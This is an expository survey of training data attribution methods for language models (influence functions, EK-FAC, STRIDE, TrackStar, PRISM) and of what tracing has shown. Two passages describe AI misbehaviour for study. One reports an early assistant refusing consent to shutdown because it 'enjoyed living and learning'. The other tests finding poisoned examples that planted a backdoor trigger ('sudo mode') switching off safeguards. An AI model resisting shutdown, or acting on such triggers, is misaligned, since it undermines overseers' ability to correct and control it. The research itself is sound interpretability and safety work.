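One training step on document z changes the parameters from θ to θ − ηg_z, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This lowers the loss on a query by approximately η(g_q · g_z). If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step helps with the query, and if they point in opposite directions, it does harm. The practical version adds this quantity over a few saved copies of the model, or checkpoints:

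score = Σ η_t (g_q · g_z at checkpoint t)

The checkpoint version doesn't require inverting a matrix, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that relying on a few checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. It also gives two copies of a page the same score. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that exact tracing would almost certainly score them differently, because the model was in a different state when it processed each one.

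According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), researchers often use only the last checkpoint. The calculation is then the same as an influence function without the inverse Hessian, so it ignores the difference between steep and flat directions.

Tracing also doesn't account for how later training alters an earlier change. For example, suppose the one-parameter model starts at 0 and trains once on 1, then 2, then 6, moving halfway to each number.

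| Number | Prediction before | Prediction after | Movement at that step | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 3.625 | 2.375 | 2.375 |

Tracing would credit each number with the movement shown in the fourth column. But each later step halves the effect of the earlier ones, so only a quarter of the first movement remains at the end. If the model skipped the number 1, it would finish at 3.5 instead of 3.625. In a fully trained model, removing 1 would instead raise the mean from 3 to 4.

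Unrolled differentiation treats the whole training run as one long formula and calculates how the final parameters depend on the weight given to a single document. It can therefore account for the order of the data, the learning rate and the change from pretraining to fine-tuning. However, it has to save the parameters at every step, which takes an impractical amount of storage for a large model.

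Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, makes this computationally feasible by dividing training into a few segments and assuming that the gradients and the Hessian have stable averages within each one. It needed six checkpoints in their experiments. SOURCE can use the EK-FAC approximation in each segment, so improvements to one method can help improve the others. For example, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) starts from EK-FAC and reduces its error with further iterations.

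### Comparing internal states

The methods that require the least computation use no gradients. They run the model on a query and on each training document, record the model's internal activity, and rank the documents by how similar the activity they produce is to the activity the query produces. Some replace this comparison with a separate model trained to predict influence.

Similar activity doesn't show that a document affected the answer. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on text containing copies of test questions, then used them to test one of these methods, AirRep. AirRep found the copy for 90% of the questions that the model had memorised and for 94% of those it hadn't. It was recognising identical text, which is useful for corroborative attribution but gives little evidence of what caused the output.

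### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replaced the inverse Hessian with a sampling procedure. They repeatedly nudge the trained model's parameters at random, while keeping them near their original values and in a region where the training loss is low. After each nudge they record the loss on the training passages and on the queries. The influence of passage z on query q is

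influence = −Cov(loss on z, loss on q)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If the covariance between the loss on a passage and the loss on an answer is positive, giving the passage more weight should lower the loss on the answer.

The procedure works even where the Hessian has no inverse, and it can estimate the influence of every token on every other token in one run. It also accounts for more of the loss's shape than a damped influence function does. But it still measures the effect of a slight change in a training example's weight. For the model that predicts the mean of 1, 2 and 6, it gives the same estimate, that removing 6 would change the prediction to 2.

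Kreer and colleagues tested models up to the size of Pythia 2.8B, for which they used 400 training sequences and 18 queries. On their largest models, the method was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC. This advantage depends on the small amount of data, because each of the 2,000 nudges in the timing runs required running the model on all the training passages and queries. Searching a full pretraining corpus this way would take far more computation than the original training.

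### Two methods from June 2026

Dagli and colleagues' method, STRIDE, estimates the influence of groups of documents and then uses those estimates to infer the influence of each document. For each group, it trains a small addition to the model that shifts its predictions as training on that group would. The researchers run a query with each addition in place, record the change in loss, and look for a set of influences for the individual documents that explains all the changes.

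This resembles testing pooled blood samples. If exactly one of seven documents matters, three overlapping groups are enough to find it, because each document can belong to a different combination of groups. In general, STRIDE looks for the list of influences w that minimises

½‖y − Mw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

Here y contains the measured changes, and M records which documents belong to which group. The last term penalises the total size of the influences, which favours explanations that involve few documents, much like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder.

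In its largest setting, STRIDE used 1,000 groups to estimate the influence of about 11.4 million examples. This is possible only if a small number of examples account for most of the effect and their influences add up. That is a strong assumption, since Grosse and colleagues found influence spread over many sequences. The additions also imitate retraining without using any retrained models. They are trained to improve predictions on a group's text, keep predictions on other text stable, and have effects that add up across groups.

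STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion training tokens. Dagli and colleagues also give examples from a 32-billion-parameter model, but they measured accuracy only on models up to the smaller size.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, asked how training on the answer would change the model's predictions of a document, rather than how training on the document would change the answer. For small changes the two effects are equal, because the influence formula gives the same result when the two gradients are swapped.

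The researchers make two copies of the model and train each for 10 steps, one to make the answer more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then measure the loss on every training passage under both copies and rank the passages by the size of the difference. This avoids computing a gradient for every passage each time someone asks about an answer, though both copies still have to process all the text. Because the ranking uses only the size of the difference and not its direction, a passage that made the answer less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

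Berdoz and colleagues tried the method on models built like GPT-2, using 230 million tokens from Wikipedia and 2 million from Project Gutenberg, an archive of books.

### The largest models and the largest corpora

The largest model in any of this work has 110 billion parameters. In September 2026, Liu, Zhou and colleagues released a software library, described in *dattri-LLM*, that runs several existing methods, including gradient comparison and EK-FAC, at that size on four graphics processors. Much of its efficiency comes from how it stores gradients. For short passages, it can store a layer's inputs and output gradients separately instead of the full gradient. With 8,192 inputs, 8,192 outputs and a passage of 512 tokens, this takes about 8 million numbers instead of 67 million. For long passages, the full gradient can be more efficient to work with, so the library estimates which form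 is better and uses that one. On average, the library was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library.

But the 110-billion-parameter test used only 512 training sequences. The table gives the largest scale for each method in these studies.

| Method | Source | Largest model, in parameters | Training text compared with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient comparison and EK-FAC in dattri-LLM | Liu and colleagues | 110 billion | 262,144 tokens |
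| EK-FAC | Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | About 5 billion tokens |
| TrackStar (random projection) | Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens |
| LoGra (random projection) | Choe and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens |
| AdamW-influence (follows the training run) | Liu and colleagues | 7 billion | 65,536 tokens |
| Bayesian influence functions | Kreer and colleagues | 2.8 billion | 400 sequences |
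| STRIDE, measured accuracy | Dagli and colleagues | 1.38 billion | 18.2 billion tokens |
| Similarity of internal states | Dagli and colleagues | 1.38 billion | 18.2 billion tokens |
| Bidirectional optimisation | Berdoz and colleagues | GPT-2 style | 230 million tokens |

None of these studies searched the whole pretraining corpus of a model with more than 8 billion parameters. For a developer that has the parameters and the data, the main obstacle is probably expense. Choe and colleagues estimate that computing gradients for all the training text takes about as much computation as one more pass of training, which often costs over $1 million. Kreer and colleagues put TrackStar's storage requirement at up to 87 terabytes. At the same rate per token, the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 would need about 3,200 terabytes.

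Even a complete search of the pretraining text would leave out the later training stages that shape a chatbot's answers. Dagli and colleagues, for example, have not yet extended STRIDE to reinforcement learning. The choice of method can also affect which documents appear influential. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could, in bad faith, pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a model's data.

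## Whether influence estimates predict the effect of changing the data

An influence score predicts what would happen if the training data changed. Researchers can test this prediction on small models by changing the data and retraining. The results have been mixed, partly because a score that correctly predicts the effect of one kind of change may be wrong about another.

### Removing, reweighting and replacing

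Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish three counterfactuals. In each, f stands for whatever the researcher measures about the trained model:

- **Removing a document** is the leave-one-out test. The effect is f(θ₋z) − f(θ), averaged over the randomness of training.
- **Reweighting a document** means counting it 1 + ε times instead of once. The effect is ∂f/∂ε at ε = 0, the rate at which f starts to change.
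- **Replacing the mixture** changes f by f(θ_w′) − f(θ_w), where w and w′ are the old and new shares of each kind of text, such as code or web pages.

Influence functions estimate the effect of changing how much weight a training example gets. For the model that predicts 3, the mean of 1, 2 and 6, they estimate that the prediction rises by 1 for each unit of weight added to the 6. The table applies that rate to two larger changes.

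| Change to the data | Predicted effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 6 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Double the weight of the 6 | +1 | +0.75 |

The second change amounts to a new mixture, in which the 6 has half the total weight instead of a third. The estimate is too large for this change, though it was too small for the removal. More data would not reliably shrink this error, because a new mixture changes the weight of many documents at once.

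### The dispute over fragile estimates

Neural networks add further problems. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small image-recognition networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones. The estimates' accuracy also depended on the training settings, the method of approximating the inverse Hessian, and the test image.

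Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered an explanation. (Two of them later worked on SOURCE.) They deleted one training example at a time, 20 for each network, and compared the influence estimates with the effects of three procedures. The first retrained the network from its original starting values. The second continued training the finished network without the example. The third looked for parameters that minimise

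(1/N) Σ D(new outputs, old outputs) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here D measures how much the network's outputs on the training data have changed, and θˢ stands for the finished network's parameters. The procedure makes the network worse at the deleted example z while keeping its other outputs and its parameters close to what they were. Bae and colleagues named the result the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF.

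The table gives rank correlations for networks that recognize handwritten digits. A value of 1 means that the estimates and the procedure rank the deleted examples in the same order, and 0 means no relationship between the two rankings.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Continuing without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
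| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates gave almost no information about the effect of retraining, but they usually predicted the PBRF well. Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch with retraining to three differences: influence functions start from the finished network, damping limits how far the parameters move, and real training stops before it converges. Errors in the calculation contributed much less. The researchers concluded that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question". Part of the mismatch may be noise, since deleting one of several thousand digits has very little effect.

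Their argument is convincing, but it limits what the estimates can be used for. The PBRF may be enough for finding mislabelled examples, but a novelist who wants to know whether a chatbot would have written a passage without her book needs to know what the model would produce if it were retrained without it. Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF as the target for their large models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) still uses it to judge estimates for groups of examples. A good score against the PBRF doesn't show that retraining without the data would have the predicted effect.

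### Tests on fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the methods on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and then asked each method which training examples had most influenced an answer. They used three tasks:

- Find the harmful examples in a mixed dataset that had made the model willing to answer harmful requests.
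- Match a test question to training examples of the same class, such as the same emotion or the same kind of arithmetic.
- Find the examples that had planted a backdoor, a phrase such as "sudo mode" that switches off the model's safeguards.

They compared RepSim, which uses the model's internal states, with three gradient-based methods: the influence functions DataInf and LiSSA, and a plain comparison of gradients. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the expected kind for Llama 2. The middle column gives the best result from the three gradient-based methods in each test.

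| Test | Best gradient-based method | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 25% of the data | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions, 5 classes | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentence transformations, 10 classes | 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, 10 classes | 99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, 1 trigger phrase | 73.0% | 100% |
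| Backdoor, 5 trigger phrases | 42.6% | 100% |

When 8% of the examples were harmful, the best gradient-based method did only as well as picking one at random. RepSim's top choice was nearly always right, but its other choices were less reliable. With Mistral and the same share of harmful examples, only 16% of RepSim's 20 highest-ranked examples were harmful.

One of the three reasons Li and colleagues give for the failures is that damping can overwhelm the Hessian, so that a pull moves the parameters about equally far in every nearly flat direction. If most directions are nearly flat, the inverse Hessian has almost no effect and the method reduces to comparing gradients. LiSSA and the plain gradient comparison did get almost identical scores in most tests. Another reason is that the accuracy of the gradient-based methods varied during fine-tuning, so it is unclear which version of the model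 to use.

The reason they consider most fundamental is that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless examples moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, as fine-tuning it on harmful ones, but the first model complied with 0.48% of harmful requests and the second with 90.95%. This argument is weaker than it looks, because two movements of equal length can go in different directions, and an influence function accounts for direction when it multiplies the movement by the gradient of the output.

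A bigger problem is that Li and colleagues mostly assumed which training examples had caused an answer. They reasonably expected harmful examples to have caused harmful answers, but a method can pass such a test just by recognising similar text, as AirRep did. In their one check that involved training, models fine-tuned on examples chosen by RepSim outperformed those fine-tuned on examples chosen by influence functions in the emotion and sentence tasks, with little difference in arithmetic. RepSim was therefore better at choosing useful training data, but the check did not test whether it could find the examples whose removal would change a given answer.

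### Errors that build up during training

Methods that follow the training run do not assume that training has finished, but they have other errors. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these errors into three groups: mismatches between the formula and the real training procedure, approximations in the formula, and small hardware effects such as rounding.

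The worst mismatch concerned the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Most developers use AdamW, in which the main part of each step is

step = η m / √v

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the parameter's gradient and v is a running average of its square. Suppose two parameters have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01. Plain gradient descent moves the first 100 times as far as the second. AdamW moves both by about η, because 1/√1 and 0.01/√0.0001 are both 1. Omitting an example also changes m and v, which affects later steps. Deng and colleagues' remedy, AdamW-influence, keeps track of these changes.

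They tested it by leaving an example out of a single training step, repeating the rest of the run and measuring the effect. With GPT-2, the rank correlation between the estimates and the measured effects rose from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate they tried. With Llama 3.2 1B it rose from 0.33 to 0.67, but it was only 0.28 at a learning rate 12 times as high.

Most of the remaining error came from assuming that effects stay proportional as they pass through each training step. The error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. In small image networks, the influence estimates ranked examples almost perfectly if the examples were used just before training ended. The growth in error over later steps is discouraging for pretraining, where a very large number of steps follow a document from the first week, although Deng and colleagues tested nothing larger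 than Llama 3.2 1B. They also found a way to estimate the size of the error for each example without retraining. In the image networks, these error estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error, so a developer might at least learn which influence estimates not to trust.

Leaving an example out of one training step is also a narrower change than removing it from the data, because models often train on the same document several times.

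### Twelve methods that often disagree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods with one another. Four used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used a separate model that measures similarity of meaning, and three used the words that texts share. The researchers fine-tuned seven base models on each of five tasks, then used every method to score 1,000 training documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

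In one of their tests, they used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. When the methods used different kinds, it exceeded 65% only if one measured shared words and the other measured similarity of meaning. Across the full rankings, the correlation between gradient methods and similarity of meaning was negligible.

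Even the gradient methods' full rankings had almost no correlation with the influence function's, although the scores of one predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Both results are possible because the pairwise test fits a separate rule for each query, and that rule can reverse the order of a method's scores.

Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the documents the methods picked. Matching by shared words often found documents with the same prompt template instead of the same subject. Other methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with questions about the model's knowledge cutoff, perhaps because both call for a standard reply.

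None of this shows which method is right. If one method ranks a news article above an encyclopedia entry and another does the opposite, removing each document and retraining might support either method, or might show that neither document mattered. Schoenegger and Roth chose not to test this because they wanted to measure agreement, not quality. Agreement between methods doesn't prove they are right either. In Li and colleagues' tests, LiSSA and the plain gradient comparison agreed closely but were usually both wrong.

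### Removing toxic documents and suppressing toxic tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens of web text. They then used EK-FAC to estimate which documents contributed most to toxic output, averaging over many toxic examples because no single one covers every kind of toxicity. They removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

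Removing up to 10% of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them cut it by 33%, but perplexity rose by 21%, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13%.

The highest-scoring documents contained many ordinary tokens such as "the", and a long document may contain only one toxic sentence. Coalson and colleagues therefore made several changes:

- They subtracted the average gradient for harmless text from the average for toxic text, so that tokens common to both would score low.
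- They scored individual tokens and treated the top 1% as candidates.
- They started with the documents that had many high-scoring tokens, and selected those tokens along with one neighbour on each side, up to 2% of the training data.
- They penalised the model during training for giving the selected tokens a high probability.

The new training loss was

−Σ log p (other tokens) + λ Σ log p (selected tokens)

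To measure toxicity, the researchers generated 25 continuations of each prompt and had a classifier score them from 0 to 1. They took the highest score for each prompt and averaged those scores across prompts. This average fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5 across four models with up to about a billion parameters. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4.

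It would be easy to credit all of this to scoring tokens instead of documents, but results for the larger Pythia-410M suggest otherwise.

| Training method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.57 | 20.8 |
| Replacing text that a toxicity classifier flagged | 0.36 | 20.6 |
| Ignoring the selected tokens (λ = 0) | 0.30 | 20.8 |
| Penalising the selected tokens (λ = 1) | 0.14 | 21.9 |

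Ignoring the selected tokens roughly halved toxicity, only slightly better than using an ordinary classifier. The rest of the reduction came from the penalty, which gives a token a weight of −1, compared with 1 in ordinary training and 0 when the token is ignored. The penalty trains the model to avoid the text, so its effect doesn't show what would happen if the model had never seen that text.

The method also needed careful tuning. Without the neighbouring tokens, toxicity fell only to 0.44, and with two neighbours on each side it was 0.48. With λ above 1, training became unstable and toxicity rose above 0.80. Fluency declined more in the larger models. Perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, an increase that Coalson and colleagues attribute to the small amount of training data.

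Scores from one model worked well for training another. Scoring a billion tokens with Llama 3.2 1B would take 145 hours on one graphics processor. Using Pythia-160M and some shortcuts took 7.5 hours and gave similar results. This suggests that the scores mostly identify text that would make any model more toxic, rather than text that shaped one model in particular.

### Five kinds of evidence

Matlin and colleagues use this experiment to show that claims about training data need different kinds of evidence. They separate five questions in a position paper that has no experiments of its own.

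| Question | Relevant evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Influence estimates for a stated output and counterfactual | Whether the same data would be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Reading the text and comparing rival explanations | Whether the model relied on the pattern that people noticed |
| Does the relationship hold in new cases? | Predictions tested on fresh evidence | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
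| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that also looks for side effects | Whether the reason for the change was correct, and whether it works elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account linking data, internal activity and behaviour | Which data would be best for future training |

The rows don't have to come in order. Coalson and colleagues' strongest evidence concerns the fourth row, because they trained models on the changed objective and measured toxicity and fluency. They also have some evidence for the fifth row. In ordinary Pythia-1B, toxic words started to become likely around the tenth layer, whereas in the version trained with the penalty, their average probability did not exceed 0.004 at any layer.

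According to Matlin and colleagues, two things remain unknown. All the models that Coalson and colleagues trained from scratch used the same sample of web text, so whatever made the selected tokens harmful might not be a good guide to other text. A cheaper token classifier might also do as well once the cost of the influence calculation counts against the method. (Matlin and colleagues overstate one result. They write that subtle toxicity such as stereotyping also fell 4 to 10 times, but Coalson and colleagues reported reductions of 2.1 to 2.8 times on the same prompts.)

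The distinction between past contribution and future value matters most to developers choosing data. Text that taught a model basic arithmetic may have greatly influenced its answers, but adding more of the same text might not help. The novelist wants to know about past contribution, so evidence that a filter improves the next model doesn't help her.

### Models built to be traceable

Some researchers would rather change the model than improve the estimates. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, describe PRISM, a transformer with a different final step. (Two of the four researchers work only at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models.) PRISM learns a set of prototypes, each of which is a list of numbers that training pulls towards a cluster of similar passages. To predict a token, it finds the few prototypes closest to its final internal state z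 and computes

scores = Wr + a₁Wp₁ + a₂Wp₂ + …

Here p₁ and p₂ are prototypes, a₁ and a₂ are their nonnegative strengths, and W is the matrix that turns an internal state into a score for every token. The remainder, r, is the part of z that the prototypes don't account for.

One of their prompts is about a boy who learns that people can mend broken things. It ends "with a little", and the model might continue with "help", "glue" or "love". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "glue" gets 1.5 points from a prototype for mending toys, 0.5 from one for craft materials and 1 from the remainder. Someone could look up the training passages nearest to the two prototypes, but those passages would not explain the remainder, which is a third of the score. Training penalises a large remainder but doesn't force it to zero.

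Ley and colleagues trained versions with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. Their average accuracy on standard tests was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of matching ordinary models, and sometimes higher. Estimating the influence of training data was about 500 times as fast as with existing methods using the same amount of memory. The researchers could also suppress a prototype to stop an unwanted behaviour without further training.

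However, only the last step is traceable. The earlier layers are the same as in an ordinary transformer, so the prototypes don't explain how the prompt produced the final state, or which training documents led those layers to produce it. A prototype also represents the centre of a cluster rather than a particular passage, so common material raises the same problem as the many pages that give the moon's diameter.

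The largest PRISM model is also far smaller than a commercial chatbot, and it was trained on less than 1% as many tokens as were used to pretrain Olmo 3. Ley and colleagues could add prototypes to a finished model, but they got the clearest prototypes by training the whole model with them from the start. A developer who wanted the full benefit would have to pay for a new pretraining run.

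## What tracing has shown about the origins of answers and behaviour

Researchers have used influence estimates to study where a model's facts, reasoning, attention heads and bad behaviour come from. Li and colleagues found that these estimates did poorly on fine-tuned models, so a finding is most convincing when researchers have also changed the training text and measured the effect.

### The assistant that refused to be shut down

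In 2023, Grosse and colleagues looked for the training text that influenced an answer from an early version of Anthropic's assistant. Someone had told the assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. It refused, saying it enjoyed living and learning.

In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences shared little with the answer except short strings of words. One was about bishops in America after the Revolution, and another was about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". In a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These two passages had few words in common with the answer but shared a similar theme.

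Other questions showed the same change with size. Grosse and colleagues found no near-identical sentences in the training text they searched, and concluded that the assistant was imitating characters from its training data. They consider this only weak evidence against the idea that it was planning to protect itself, because an ability to plan might come from so many examples that none would stand out.

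The researchers analysed only models smaller than the one that gave the answer, and their estimates ignored fine-tuning. They also usually left out sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these tended to look irrelevant. This is a reasonable way to remove noise, but it makes the published examples look more coherent than the full rankings.

The influence on each answer was spread across a great many training sequences. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of 5 million sequences, or 50,000, supplied between 12 and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 means that one more copy of the sequence would make the whole answer about 11% more likely.

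The method did detect copying when the researchers tested it on six famous passages. The top results always contained the passage. For the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the most influential sequence was a review of a different novel that quoted the line. Its score was only 0.009, probably because many other pages also quote the line.

### Pages that state a fact and pages that teach it

A page can state a fact without much helping a model learn it. Grosse and colleagues invented a president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and estimated how much various training sentences would help a model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". The estimates were high for sentences that gave the office before the name, even when the wording changed. The estimate was much lower for "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", and removing the office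 from that sentence made no difference.

The same effect appeared in translation. For a question that required translating English into Mandarin, one bilingual text had an influence score of 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first. The Mandarin alone scored 0.020. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model represents the words it has read in its lower layers and the words it is about to predict in its upper layers, so the two orders train different parameters. However, influence functions only describe small changes to a finished model, and full training might still enable a model to use a fact learned in one order when it needs the other.

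Chang and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model with 5,415 prompts about real facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. For each prompt, they ranked every passage in the training data in three ways: by estimated influence (TrackStar), by shared words (BM25) and by similarity of meaning (Gecko). They then gave the model one extra training step on each of the top ten passages and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

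| Ranking method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was therefore better at finding text that supports a fact, and TrackStar was better at finding text that changed the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, while those TrackStar selected raised it by 0.90%.

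Many of the influential passages seem to have helped the model make an educated guess. When it had to name the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the most influential passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and may have inferred the city from the first name. For the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin, the top passage was about an orchestra from Amsterdam. Other results were probably noise, such as a comics podcast that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

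The extra training step measures which passages would teach the finished model more, and these may not be the ones that taught it originally. Chang and colleagues point out that a model may learn very common facts early, after which the pages that taught them have little effect. This weakens the result for common facts, but it doesn't easily explain why other passages had more effect than pages stating an obscure fact.

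The gap between the passages that support an answer and those that influence it narrowed as models grew and trained on more text. It may be smaller still in current commercial models, which have far more than 8 billion parameters.

Tests on small collections can also make a method look much better than it is. Chang and colleagues scored an earlier method, TRAK, by how high it ranked the first supporting sentence, where 1 means that a supporting sentence always came top. TRAK scored 0.401 when ranking about 300 sentences and 0.001 when ranking 19.6 million.

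### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to factual questions with their answers to simple mathematics questions. The models were two versions of Command R, from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 questions of each kind, and the researchers used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer. They then checked whether the 500 most influential documents contained the answer.

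| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematics questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The larger model was asked more obscure factual questions, which probably explains its lower figure. These results, like Chang and colleagues', suggest that documents containing a fact often influence the answer, but that many other documents do too.

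For the mathematics questions, by contrast, the influential documents rarely contained the particular calculation required, but they often explained how to do it. A question might ask for the slope of the line through the points (1, 2) and (4, 11), which is (11 − 2) / (4 − 1), or 3. For all 20 slope questions in the larger model, and 16 of the 20 in the smaller one, the 100 most influential documents included a formula or a program for calculating slopes. One was a JavaScript function that returned the equation of a line.

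A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others. Similar-looking questions that required no reasoning mostly showed no such pattern, which suggests that the slope questions' similar appearance was not the only cause. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents that contained steps of the answer but ranked outside the top 500 for influence, so the answers were not simply missing from the data.

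Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead have relied on rare documents outside the 5 million they sampled from the pretraining data. That seems unlikely for sums as simple as (7 − 4) × 7. Their account fits poorly with one result from the larger model, where influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts. They had expected the opposite if reasoning drew on a broader range of text, though they say the difference may be noise.

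Later training experiments support the general idea that models can learn procedures separately from facts. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) first trained models on abstract sequences generated by simple rules. Different rules improved different skills, and some brought no benefit. For multiplication, this training helped more than ordinary web text did. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that such training also improved results on two tests of commonsense reasoning. But these sequences are very different from a web page that explains slopes, so neither study directly confirms what Ruis and colleagues found.

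The role of computer code is less settled. Ruis and colleagues found that documents from StackExchange, a question-and-answer network, were ten times as common among the documents that most influenced reasoning as in the training data overall. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that difficult mathematics and easy code were especially helpful across the two subjects.

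*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses finer categories of training text and attributes improvements in reasoning to structured reasoning in the text, rather than to code, the common explanation. This would fit the slope results, where pages of mathematics were influential as well as programs.

### The text behind induction heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced components of a model, rather than its answers, to training samples. They mainly studied induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, for example by predicting "Sally" after "Aunt" when "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text. The usual influence function estimates a training sample's effect on the loss for an answer. They changed it to estimate the effect on a score for how well the head does its job, and to cover only the head's own parameters.

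They calculated this for Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, using all the training text from the period in which the heads form, and then reran that part of the training. The heads formed more slowly when the most influential samples, up to 10% of the total, were ignored, and sooner when those samples were repeated. Ignoring or repeating random samples made almost no difference. The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text changed in step with the heads.

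The most influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML files with recurring tags, mathematical documents written in LaTeX, and a meaningless string that began "AczgAczgAczg". This makes sense because an induction head lowers the loss most on repetitive text. If the same is true of larger models, XML files may contribute more than stories about aunts to forming the head that completes "Aunt Sally".

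However, the heads eventually reached a similar strength whichever samples the researchers ignored or repeated. They continued to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples during the critical period. The influential text mostly affected how quickly the heads formed, so it would be wrong to call it their source. Chen and colleagues also ranked training text for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but they didn't retrain those models to check the rankings.

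Grosse and colleagues had warned that their influence functions could not model the formation of induction heads, which requires several sets of parameters to change together. The retraining results don't contradict this, because a formula can identify text that speeds up a change without being able to predict the change.

Chen and colleagues then had a language model write programs that generated text with similar patterns. Adding this text raised the heads' scores by about 10 to 16% in all four Pythia models. For the largest model, text based on the smallest model's rankings worked better than text based on its own. Like Coalson and colleagues' toxicity scores, the estimates seem to have picked out a generally useful kind of text rather than something particular to one model.

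### Finding the data behind unwanted behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave maliciously on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tried to find the training examples responsible.

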